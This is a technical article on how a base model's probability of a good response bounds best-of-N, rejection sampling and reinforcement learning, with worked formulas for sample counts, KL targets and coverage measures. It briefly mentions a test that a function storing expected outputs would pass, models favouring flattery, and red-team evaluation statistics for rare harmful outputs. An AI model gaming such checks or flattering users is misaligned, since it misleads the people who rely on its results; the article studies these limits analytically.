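# How a base model's probability of good behaviour limits alignment by sampling

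## Choosing among a base model's responses: the terms of the problem

A language model can give many different responses to one prompt because it chooses each piece of text by a random draw. Developers who want better behaviour from a model often draw several responses, judge them, and either keep the best one or train the model on the good ones. Both methods depend on good responses turning up among the draws. Much of the work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, uses these methods, as does much of the training that has made models good at mathematics and programming.

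Suppose a prompt asks for a proof of a lemma, and the model produces a valid proof once in 10,000 draws. The model can, in some sense, do the task, but whether drawing responses and choosing among them reliably yields a valid proof depends on that probability.

### One string and many good strings

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 10,000 to 100,000. Given the prompt and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program draws one token accordingly, appends it, and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the response. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

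P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1–2) × …

These numbers measure how typical a text is. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that a high probability means "typical, not correct", since nothing in the initial training objective refers to whether a statement is true.

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a response of several hundred tokens nearly always has a tiny probability, even when the model is confident. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimated how many tokens a model effectively chooses among at each step. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, the figure was 1.28 on a set of science and mathematics questions, so most steps leave little choice. A typical 200-token answer would still have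 a probability of only about one in 3 × 10²¹ (1.28²⁰⁰). At the same settings, the model answered 78.5% of the questions correctly.

The two figures fit together because a vast number of strings count as a correct answer. They differ in wording, in the order of the steps and in what they leave out, and their probabilities add up. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) makes the same point about short answers: the probability of a string that expresses an idea is not the probability of the idea. What matters for sampling is the total over all good responses, which Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, write as

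p = sum of P(y | prompt) over every correct response y.

The base probability, p, is the chance that one draw is good. In the example, p is 1/10,000, which may be the combined probability of millions of valid proofs, each far less likely than that.

The base model is the model that generates the responses, before any selection or further training. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, include models already trained in how to behave through example answers and human feedback. Other researchers, including Yang and colleagues, use the term only for models without such training.

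p also depends on the prompt and the sampling settings. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, while top-p, another common setting, discards the least likely tokens at each step. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 and stopped discarding tokens, the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3-70B fell from 78% to 63.5%, while the chat version lost under three points. The formula that turns a network's scores into probabilities never yields exactly zero, so in principle every string has some chance, but top-p can reduce a very small chance to zero.

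### Verifiers and reward models

Choosing among responses requires some way to tell which are good. A verifier is a check that correctly determines whether a finished response is good. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives two simple examples. In the first, a model adds up the primes below 20 and puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program checks whether the box contains 77. In the second, a model writes a function for the Fibonacci numbers, and a program runs it on three inputs whose outputs are known.

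These checks meet the definition to different degrees. The first accepts 77 however the model got it. The second would pass a function that just stored the three expected outputs. A proof checker examines every step, so it is much harder to pass in such ways, which makes the lemma a clear example.

Nobody can write a comparable program to check whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is warranted. Developers instead use a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and outputs a score. Huang and colleagues distinguish this score from what they call the true reward, which is what the developer actually cares about, such as human approval, a proof checker's verdict or a set of passed tests. The reward model estimates the true reward and can be wrong.

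### The methods and their shared limit

Best-of-N is the simplest method. It draws N responses independently, scores them and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

Rejection sampling, as statisticians use the term, has no fixed N. It draws a response, accepts or discards it by a set rule, and repeats until it accepts one. With a proof checker, the rule is to accept only valid proofs.

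Fine-tuning on selected samples also changes the model. The developer draws a batch of responses to each prompt (Lambert reports 10 to 30 or more), selects the best, and trains the model to imitate them, as it would with examples written by people. Language-model developers often call this rejection sampling too.

Reinforcement learning on sampled responses applies the same idea repeatedly. The model produces several responses to a prompt, each receives a reward, an update makes the well-rewarded ones more probable, and the next batch comes from the updated model. The variants have much in common, and Davis and Recht treat each as ordinary training on the model's own outputs, with a weight attached to every output. In REINFORCE, the oldest variant, a correct response has weight one and an incorrect response weight zero. In GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model,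 the weight is the response's reward minus the average reward for the group of responses to the same prompt, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Davis and Recht then show that each choice of weights amounts to raising some increasing function of p. For REINFORCE the function is p itself, and for GRPO it is close to the arcsine of the square root of p. For fine-tuning on correct samples it is close to log p, because the gradient of log p (the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises it fastest) equals the average gradient of log P(y | prompt) over correct responses y. A developer who samples until a correct response appears and then trains on it is therefore following a noisy estimate of the gradient of log p.

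In all of these methods, a response that is never drawn has no direct influence. Suppose a developer draws 16 attempts at the lemma and all of them fail, as they nearly always will when the chance of a valid proof is one in 10,000. Best-of-16 returns a failed proof, and rejection sampling keeps drawing. Fine-tuning has no valid proof to select. In GRPO, every reward equals the group average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Davis and Recht say that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no refinement of the algorithm will make progress.

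The mention of the engineer matters because a person who can write a valid proof can add it to the training data. Reinforcement learning is also less constrained than best-of-N, because p is only its starting condition and not a fixed limit. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that best-of-N always samples from the base model, whereas reinforcement learning samples from a model that changes as it trains. *TailSFT* (2026) allows that practice on easier prompts may raise the chance of success on harder ones, but notes that the initial probability still determines how much there is to learn from before any such transfer.

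### The distribution to aim for

"Always give a good response" turns out to be an incomplete goal. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, observes that a model which repeats one memorised correct answer earns exactly the same average reward as one which keeps the base model's full variety of correct answers. A developer has to say which is preferable. The target policy is the distribution over responses that one would like to sample from, and the usual way to choose it is to ask for high reward at a small distance from the base model. This is the KL-regularised objective:

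maximise (average reward under π) − β × KL(π ‖ base).

The candidate policy π is a distribution over responses to the prompt. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from the base model, which is the average of log(π(y)/base(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as π favours responses that are rarer under the base model. The number β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

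The objective has an exact solution, known as the tilted distribution:

target(y) = base(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Writing out KL(π ‖ target) and rearranging shows that the objective equals β × [log Z − KL(π ‖ target)]. Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and vanishes only when π is the target, so the target is the unique best choice. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as an update of beliefs, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The source of the reward makes no difference to the mathematics. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, the same objective serves for human preferences and for verified correctness.

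When the reward is simply one for a good response and zero for any other, tilting multiplies the odds of a good response by exp(1/β). Dymetman's formulas then give the share of good responses in the target for any p and β:

| β | Good responses in the target, if p is 1 in 10 | Good responses in the target, if p is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.5% |
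| 0.1 | 99.96% | 69% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A value of β that makes the stronger model almost perfect barely changes the weaker one, so Dymetman would rather have developers specify the share of good responses they want than a value of β.

As β shrinks towards zero, the tilted distribution approaches the base model conditioned on success. In the example, every valid proof becomes 10,000 times as probable, everything else drops to zero, and the valid proofs keep their proportions to one another. Rejection sampling with a verifier draws from this distribution. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for any β, which accepts each draw with a probability proportional to exp(reward/β). So a developer with a proof checker already knows the target and has a correct procedure for sampling from it. But the procedure needs many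 draws, and β does nothing to reduce that number. The target distribution can contain 69% valid proofs while only one in 10,000 of the base model's draws is valid. And because the target is the base model's probability times a factor, a response with probability zero under the base model has probability zero at every β.

Trained models do not always reach this target. Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models have dropped the KL term, so the objective no longer specifies a single distribution. Even with the term, the network may be unable to represent the solution. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid. The policy under training could see only the previous token when choosing the next one, so it had no direct way to match the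 last token to the first. At β = 0.1, it put 97% of its probability on one valid sequence and almost none on the other eight. This deliberately small example shows that a policy can have a high success rate and still match the target poorly.

### What "good" can mean

The arithmetic is the same whether p is the probability of a correct, honest or harmless response. Most measurements, however, concern correctness, because it is easier to check. Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 means judging tens of thousands of responses, which is practical for a proof checker but hardly feasible for a panel of people deciding whether each answer was candid. Training has a similar bias, since reinforcement learning with verified rewards suits mathematics and code that are easy to check but does not extend to tasks that are hard to verify, according to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026).

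They carry over to honesty or harmlessness only partly. A valid proof may be rare because it is hard to find, whereas an honest answer to a user seeking praise may need no skill and be rare only because earlier training favoured flattery. If both have the same p, a method that only draws and selects would need as many draws for one as for the other. A better prompt or a little training might well help far more with the honest answer than with the proof.

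## How many samples a rare good response takes

With a verifier that never errs, the number of draws a developer needs depends only on p.

### Waiting for the first success

Each draw fails with probability 1 − p. Repeated draws from the same model, with the same prompt and settings, are independent, so all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

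*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar et al., 2026) applies this formula to each problem separately because p varies widely between problems. For the lemma, where p is one in 10,000, 16 draws have only a 0.16% chance of producing a valid proof.

If each draw has probability p of producing a good response, a developer who keeps drawing until one appears needs 1/p draws on average. The first draw fails with probability 1 − p, and the wait then starts again, so the average wait W satisfies W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p. Individual waits vary widely, and for small p about 37% of them exceed this average. For a 95% chance of at least one good response in N draws, the probability that all N fail, (1 − p)^N, must fall to 0.05. This gives N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p for small p, since ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

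| p | Average draws to first success | Draws for a 95% chance | Tokens for a 95% chance | Time at 10,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 | 299 | 299,000 | 30 seconds |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 29,956 | 30 million | 50 minutes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 3 million | 3 billion | 3.5 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 3 billion | 3 trillion | 9.5 years |

The token counts assume responses of 1,000 tokens, and the speed is only an illustration. Because the draws are independent, a developer can spread them over many machines, which shortens the wait but leaves the token count unchanged. Thirty million tokens may be worth generating for an important lemma, but three trillion would rarely be worth generating for one answer.

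A developer with a verifier can stop sampling at the first good response. If each draw is good with probability p and the developer gives up after 3/p draws, this takes about 0.95/p draws on average, about a third of what best-of-N uses if it always draws the full 3/p.

### The N-fold ceiling

Best-of-N can return a response from a set A only if at least one of its N draws falls in A. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. Each draw falls in A with probability base(A), so

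P(best-of-N returns a response in A) ≤ N × base(A).

The set A can be a single string, all valid proofs or all flattering answers. The proof of the ceiling doesn't use the scores, so the ceiling applies to any rule for picking one of N draws, however good or bad the scorer. If the base model produces a valid proof 0.01% of the time, best-of-16 can raise that to at most 0.16%, and no selection rule can reach 50% with fewer than 5,000 draws. More generally, Sriraman and Block (2026) conclude in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that N must be very large if the base model gives high-reward responses much less probability than the policy one hopes to match does.

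An exact formula shows which responses come near the ceiling. *BOND* (2024) derives it by asking where in the sequence of draws the winning response y first appears. If it first appears at position i, the i − 1 earlier draws must all score below y, and the N − i later ones must score no higher than y. Let a be the chance that a base-model draw scores below y, and b the chance that it scores no higher. When no two different responses tie,

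P(best-of-N returns y) = base(y) × (sum over i from 1 to N of a^(i−1) × b^(N−i)).

Each of the N terms lies between zero and one, so the sum cannot exceed N. The sum is close to N for a rare response that outscores nearly everything else. For a rare response with a middling score, a and b are both about one half, and best-of-16 makes the response roughly 2,000 times less likely. The multiplier depends only on how a response ranks among the base model's draws. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* to estimate the multiplier from samples alone, which helps when a commercial model returns text but no probabilities.

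The ceiling also limits how far best-of-N can move from the base model in KL divergence. Many papers gave that divergence as exactly log N − (N − 1)/N, using natural logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that this expression is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward favours 1. Best-of-N can at most output 1 every time, so its divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The formula gives 3.6 at N = 100 and keeps growing with N.

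The expression is accurate when each response is so improbable that the N draws are unlikely to repeat one, and no two responses have the same score. Long responses usually meet the first condition. A pass/fail verifier violates the second because it gives all valid proofs the same score. The divergence then never exceeds log(1/p).

The expression is useful even as an upper bound because it grows slowly with the number of draws. The divergence is at most 1.8 for 16 draws and 8.2 for 10,000. Best-of-N needs more than e^D draws to reach a divergence of D from the base model.

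### What a run of failures shows

Developers seldom know p in advance, and sometimes they have only a run of failures to estimate it from. If n draws have all failed, the 95% upper bound on p is the largest value that would produce such a run at least 5% of the time. It satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had seen no deaths or complications in more than 30 patients.

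After 16 failed attempts at the lemma, p could therefore still be as high as 17%. Ten thousand failures lower that bound to 0.03%, but no finite number of failures lowers it to zero. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average still has a 37% chance of failing 10,000 times in a row.

A developer who mistook the bound 3/n for an estimate of p would expect a success within about n/3 further draws, but the failures are just as compatible with a far smaller p, or with zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can lead to poor predictions and decisions later, and recommends combining the count with other knowledge about the event.

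The same arithmetic applies to safety tests, where the rare event is a harmful response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If a model produces no harmful response to any of them, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that responds harmfully once in 1,000 responses would pass the test 59% of the time. Reducing that figure to below 5% would take 2,995 prompts.

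These numbers depend on the trials being independent. That assumption is safer for repeated draws on one prompt than for a benchmark with many prompts written from the same template. By Kaur's correction, 520 prompts in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, give about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

Evaluation sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions each day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). At a harm rate of one in a million, a test of 2,000 queries would produce no harmful responses 99.8% of the time, while a billion queries would produce about 1,000.

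Jones and colleagues found that many queries had a small chance of drawing out a harmful answer, including some that the model refused on most attempts. In most of their experiments, they computed the model's probability of a specified harmful output for each query and extrapolated from the ten highest values, rather than sampling until a harmful answer appeared, which could take a long time. With 900 queries, they forecast the risk from 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse tests. However, a specified output covers only some of the ways to give a harmful answer.

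### Finding good responses and removing bad ones

Sampling takes far fewer draws when most responses are acceptable and the aim is to remove a few bad ones. Beirami and colleagues analyse rejection sampling that accepts any response whose reward reaches a threshold. If a draw reaches the threshold with probability w, the procedure needs 1/w draws on average. It multiplies the probability of every acceptable response by 1/w, so the resulting distribution's divergence from the base model is log(1/w).

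For sampling a rare good response, w equals the response's probability p. If p is 1 in 10,000, the procedure needs 10,000 draws on average, and the divergence is 9.2. For removing a set of bad responses with total probability q, w equals 1 − q. If q is 1%, the procedure needs 1.01 draws on average and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1.01, and the divergence is 0.01. Even if half of all responses are bad, the procedure needs only two draws on average.

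Best-of-N has the same asymmetry, because it can raise a probability at most N-fold but can lower one by a larger factor. With two draws and a perfect verifier, a 1% chance of a good response rises to 1.99%, while a 1% chance of a bad response falls to 0.01%, because both draws would have to be bad.

The number of samples needed to get an acceptable response depends on the total probability of acceptable responses, however the developer words the goal. A model that is honest 99% of the time usually gives an honest answer on the first sample, but one that flatters 9,999 times in 10,000 takes 10,000 samples on average to give a response without flattery.

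Removing rare failures does require a reliable detector. Suppose it misses a fraction m of bad responses and never rejects a good one. The share of bad responses among those it accepts is

qm / (1 − q + qm).

If 1% of the base model's responses are bad (q) and the detector misses 10% of those (m), about one in 1,000 accepted responses is bad. Allowing more draws does not help, because sampling stops at the first response the detector accepts, even if it is bad. Reducing the share to one in a million requires a detector that misses only about one bad response in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence requires testing the detector on about 30,000 bad responses without a miss. At q = 1%, the base model would have to generate about 3 million responses to supply them.

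Much of the work thus shifts from generating responses to testing the detector. Developers can collect failures faster by provoking them, but a detector that catches provoked failures may miss those that arise in ordinary use. If the detector wrongly rejects some good responses, the procedure only needs a few more draws. In a search for rare good responses, however, a verifier can wrongly accept more bad responses than it correctly accepts good ones.

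### Long responses

Length is one common reason for a tiny p. Suppose a response must be right at each of H steps, and each step has a 0.9 chance of being right if all the earlier ones were. Then p = 0.9^H, and it takes 1/0.9^H draws on average to get a right response.

| Steps | Average draws at 0.9 per step | Average draws at 0.99 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 194 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 38,000 | 2.7 |
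| 200 | 1.4 billion | 7.5 |

If each step succeeds with probability 0.9, every 22 additional steps multiply the number of draws needed by about ten. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the same formula for task length. The chance of success drops below one half after 7 steps at 0.9 accuracy per step, 69 steps at 0.99 and 693 steps at 0.999. On a long task, a modest gain in accuracy per step can therefore improve the chance of success more than any practical number of extra draws.

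Real errors are less regular than independent compounding assumes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Sinha and colleagues tested it by giving models a dictionary of words and numbers and asking them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but among those answering without written reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy per turn declined as the conversation grew, and declined further when the researchers planted errors in earlier turns. Earlier errors had little effect on models that reasoned before answering.

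Comparisons across tasks are harder to interpret. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If that success rate compounded, it would have completed 33.0% of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. The paper attributes such gaps to agents persisting in an error once they have made it. This could explain the gap only if agents normally recover from some errors, since under strict compounding the first error already means failure. Another model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short episodes and 25% of very long ones, which suggests that the long tasks were harder from the start.

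The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate over the length of a task, measured by the time a person would need. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord has since concluded that this rate declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates across different tasks cannot establish this. If each task has its own constant rate, the pooled rate still appears to fall, because agents fail the hard tasks early, leaving the easy ones.

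A per-step accuracy therefore gives only a rough estimate of p, although the waiting-time formulas hold however p arises. The position of the first error also matters, because an independent redraw has to repeat the correct steps before it, which methods that reuse partial progress avoid. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the model Claude to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error that led to failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run.

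## Measuring the distance from the base model to the desired behaviour

With a proof checker, a developer only needs to know the base probability p, because all valid proofs are equally good. Many other targets change the probabilities of different responses by different factors. For example, a tilted distribution for a graded reward might double the probability of one response, multiply another's by a million and halve a third's. The number of samples needed to reproduce such a target depends on all of these factors, and the usual summaries of them can differ by many orders of magnitude.

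### Origins in reinforcement learning

The first summaries of this kind come from reinforcement learning theory, well before modern language models. An agent moves between states by taking actions, and an algorithm trained on states drawn from some distribution μ learns to predict the long-run reward available from each state. Its average error over μ can be small even when its error is large in a state that is rare under μ, which matters if the agent's policy leads to that state.

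Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, trace the idea to Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, where the key constant is

C = the largest value of P(next state | state, action) / μ(next state).

If C is 20, no action leads to any state with more than 20 times the probability that μ gives it, so one step can multiply an average error by at most 20. C is large when actions have predictable results, because an action that always leads to the same state s has a ratio of 1/μ(s), which is infinite if μ never samples s.

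Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, relaxed the condition. They let the agent follow any policies for m steps and define c(m) as the largest ratio between the probability of then being in some state and the probability under μ. They call a weighted average of these numbers the discounted-average concentrability coefficient:

(1 − γ)² × [c(1) + 2γc(2) + 3γ²c(3) + …].

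The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives distant steps less weight. In their main theorem, a larger coefficient gives a larger bound on the loss that remains no matter how many samples the algorithm uses.

Both constants are pessimistic because they allow for every policy the agent might follow. Kakade and Langford had used a less demanding constant in 2002. It compares the sampling distribution only with, roughly, the states that the optimal policy visits, as *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) points out. In *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári later replaced the largest ratio with an average of the squared ratio, so that one badly sampled state no longer determines the result.

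Theorists of language models have taken over both changes. They compare the base model with a single target policy, often use averages, and usually apply the ratio to whole responses. (A per-step version matters for methods that guide partial responses.)

### Four summaries of one ratio

For each response y, let

w(y) = target(y) / base(y).

The four measures summarise how w varies over responses drawn from the target.

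| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Worst-case ratio, C_max | the largest value of w(y) |
| Average ratio, C_avg | the average of w(y) when y comes from the target |
| KL divergence | the average of log w(y) when y comes from the target |
| Coverage profile, Cov_N | the probability that w(y) ≥ N when y comes from the target |

Either of the first two may be called the coverage coefficient, or the concentrability coefficient in reinforcement learning. The average ratio under the target distribution equals the average squared ratio under the base model, because target(y) = base(y) × w(y). *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) notes that it also equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, another common measure of the difference between distributions.

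*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the coverage profile, a curve with one value for every N. Despite the name, a high value means poor coverage. If Cov_1000 is 0.2, a fifth of the target's responses are at least 1,000 times as likely under the target as under the base model.

When the target is the base model conditioned on a good response, w is 1/p for every good response, so the four measures agree. Both ratios are 1/p, the KL divergence is ln(1/p), and the profile is 1 for every N up to 1/p and 0 beyond it. For the lemma, where p is 1 in 10,000, both ratios are 10,000, the divergence is 9.2, and the profile drops to 0 beyond N = 10,000.

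The agreement depends on choosing that target. Suppose the target is instead a policy that always writes one particular proof word for word, and the base model produces that exact text with probability 10⁻³⁰. Both ratios are now 10³⁰, although a developer who accepts any valid proof still needs only about 10,000 draws. A distance to one policy can therefore exaggerate the difficulty of a task that has many solutions. As a partial remedy for reasoning problems, Chen and colleagues suggest computing the profile for final answers alone, ignoring differences in the reasoning that leads to them.

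### Where the measures disagree

Consider a target that gives probability 10⁻⁴ to a response whose base probability is 10⁻¹⁰, and otherwise matches the base model. That response has w = 10⁶. All the others have w ≈ 0.9999, since together they give up a ten-thousandth of their probability. The measures are then:

C_max = 10⁶

C_avg = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁶ + 0.9999 × 0.9999 ≈ 101

KL = 10⁻⁴ × ln 10⁶ + 0.9999 × ln 0.9999 ≈ 0.0013

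Cov_1000 = 10⁻⁴

Rejection sampling can reproduce the target exactly by accepting each draw from the base model with probability w(y)/C_max, where C_max is the worst-case ratio. This takes C_max draws on average, or a million here. But the base model's distribution already matches the target except for about 0.01% of the probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, using a single draw from the base model therefore lowers the average reward by at most about 0.0001.

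The average ratio of 101 is no better as a guide. A target conditioned on a good response with base-model probability p = 1/101 has the same average ratio, but a single draw from the base model fails 99% of the time. The average combines how much of the target the base model undersamples with how severely it does so. The profile separates the two. Cov_1000 is 10⁻⁴ in the first case, while in the second the profile stays at 1 until N exceeds 101.

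Sampling until the rare response itself appears takes far more draws, 10 billion on average, because this is a different target that puts all its probability on that response and has a worst-case ratio of 10¹⁰.

Long responses also make the measures differ. In a version of an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, a response consists of 1,000 independent two-way choices. The base model picks the better option half the time, and the target picks it 60% of the time. The ratio w is largest when all 1,000 choices are the better ones, at 1.2¹⁰⁰⁰ or about 10⁷⁹, but even the target almost never produces such a response.

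| | Any valid proof, p = 10⁻⁴ | One neglected response | 1,000 choices, 50% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| C_max | 10,000 | 1 million | 10⁷⁹ |
| C_avg | 10,000 | 101 | 10¹⁷ |
| exp(KL) | 10,000 | 1.001 | 6 × 10⁸ |
| N at which Cov_N falls to 1% or less | just over 10,000 | 1 | 10¹⁵ |

The first three rows are always in the same order. The average ratio cannot exceed the largest ratio, and exp(KL) cannot exceed the average ratio, because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. Theorems that assume the largest ratio is modest are of little use for the case in the last column. Sriraman and Block consider that assumption unlikely to hold for the long outputs of current models, unless the reward is pass or fail.

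### Why the profile governs best-of-N

The profile predicts how many samples are needed because choosing among N draws can raise a response's probability at most N-fold. Let A be the set of responses with w ≥ N, meaning those at least N times as likely under the target as under the base model. A has probability Cov_N under the target, so it has probability at most Cov_N/N under the base model. Best-of-N/2 can raise that at most N/2-fold, so it returns a response in A with probability at most Cov_N/2. If responses in A earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the target's expected reward is Cov_N, and best-of-N/2 achieves at most half of that.

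Sampling can also reach most of what lies outside A. Suppose a verifier checks the responses, and let s be the probability that the target gives a good response with w < N. The base model gives those same responses a probability of at least s/N. The chance that kN draws all miss them is at most (1 − s/N)^(kN), which is no more than e^(−ks). The target succeeds with probability at most Cov_N + s, and best-of-kN with probability at least 1 − e^(−ks). For any s between 0 and 1, the gap between the two is at most

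Cov_N + e^(−k).

With 5N draws, the second term is below 1%.

Chen and colleagues prove a result of this form for pass/fail rewards. When the number of draws is proportional to N, best-of-N falls short of the target by an amount of the same order as Cov_N. The first half of the argument is about the worst-case reward, so a particular task can be easier, as with the target that requires one wording of a proof. An imperfect reward model adds a further loss that can grow with the number of draws.

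The profile is a little too abrupt near its threshold. For the lemma it stands at 1 for N = 5,000, although 5,000 draws find a valid proof 39% of the time. Sriraman and Block work with a smoother relative known as the E_N-divergence:

E_N = Cov_N − N × base(A).

This is the part of the target's probability that would still be missing even if every response in A became N times as likely. For the lemma at N = 5,000, it is 1 − 5,000/10,000 = 0.5, which matches the 50% ceiling on best-of-5,000.

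### Importance sampling and the exponential of the KL divergence

The KL divergence has its own link to sampling cost, through a method for estimating averages. In importance sampling, a statistician wants the average of some quantity f under a target distribution but can draw only from another one, here the base model. The remedy is to weight each draw by w(y) and compute

(1/n) × [f(y₁)w(y₁) + … + f(yₙ)w(yₙ)].

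The formula is correct on average for any n, but it can be far off for a particular sample if that sample lacks the few responses with very large weights.

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that the method needs about exp(KL) draws, provided that log w stays close to its average. With exp(KL + t) draws, the expected error is at most a constant, which depends on f, times

e^(−t/4) + 2 × √P(log w > KL + t/2),

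where the probability is over responses from the target. Both terms shrink as t grows, and the second shrinks quickly if log w seldom strays far from its mean. With only exp(KL − t) draws, even the simplest estimate tends to fail. The weights should average one, but in a sample that small they usually average much less, because the draws miss the responses that carry most of the target's probability.

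Sanz-Alonso gives a short explanation of the lower limit on the number of draws. For any weighting of n draws, the KL divergence of the weighted sample from the unweighted one is at most log n, which it reaches when a single draw has all the weight. If the target's KL divergence from the base model is larger than log n, n draws cannot represent the target.

Statisticians have traditionally chosen n by computing the variance of the estimate, which leads to a sample size near C_avg. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this can be far more than necessary. In the example with 1,000 choices, the variance method gives 10¹⁷ draws, while exp(KL) gives 6 × 10⁸. But exp(KL) is only a rough guide. The standard deviation of log w is 6.3 here, so a shift of one standard deviation changes w by a factor of more than 500.

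Estimating the probability of a rare event requires a separate calculation. For the neglected response, exp(KL) is 1.001, and a handful of draws would be enough to estimate many ordinary averages. But if the aim is to estimate the probability that the target assigns to the neglected response, an estimate of zero would be useless, even though it would be off by only 0.0001. To get a small *relative* error, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the target with the target conditioned on the event. The conditioned target always gives the neglected response, so exp(KL) becomes 10¹⁰, the average number of draws needed for the response to appear once.

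Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replaced this approximate rule with an exact condition. They consider a sequence of problems in which the event may become rarer and the number of draws n changes with it. The estimate divided by the true probability converges to one if and only if w/n tends to zero for responses drawn from the conditioned target. Equivalently, the coverage profile Cov_(εn) must go to zero for every ε > 0.

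The condition determines whether a sample is large enough in cases where the KL rule does not. With 1,000 choices, a sample of size exp(KL) is too small, because about half of the target's responses have a w larger than exp(KL). Covering 99% of the target's responses takes N ≈ 10¹⁵.

The KL rule can also err in the other direction, by suggesting too many draws. Suppose a company's target policy answers 1% of queries with a long fixed legal notice, to which the base model gives probability e^(−1000), and otherwise matches the base model. The KL divergence is about 9.9, so the rule gives about 21,000 draws. But a single draw matches 99% of the target, and 21,000 draws would almost certainly not include the notice. The mean of log w is large because a small share of the ratios are enormous. Beh and colleagues show that only large ratios can cause such a discrepancy, since all the ratios below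 one together lower the mean by at most 1.

If the statistician draws from the original distribution and counts how often the event occurs, w is 1/p and the condition becomes np → ∞. Estimating the probability of a rare event accurately therefore takes more draws than finding one example. A developer needs about 10,000 draws on average to find a valid proof of the lemma, but about a million to measure p to within roughly 10%.

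### From KL divergence to coverage

Knowing the KL divergence does limit the profile. Chen and colleagues use the bound

Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1 + 1/N).

To bring the right-hand side down to ε, N must be about exp(KL/ε). That many draws are enough for best-of-N to come within ε of the target, but the formula is often a very poor estimate of the number needed. For the lemma, KL is ln 10,000, so with ε = 0.01 the formula gives 10⁴⁰⁰ draws, whereas about 46,000 are enough for a 99% chance of a valid proof.

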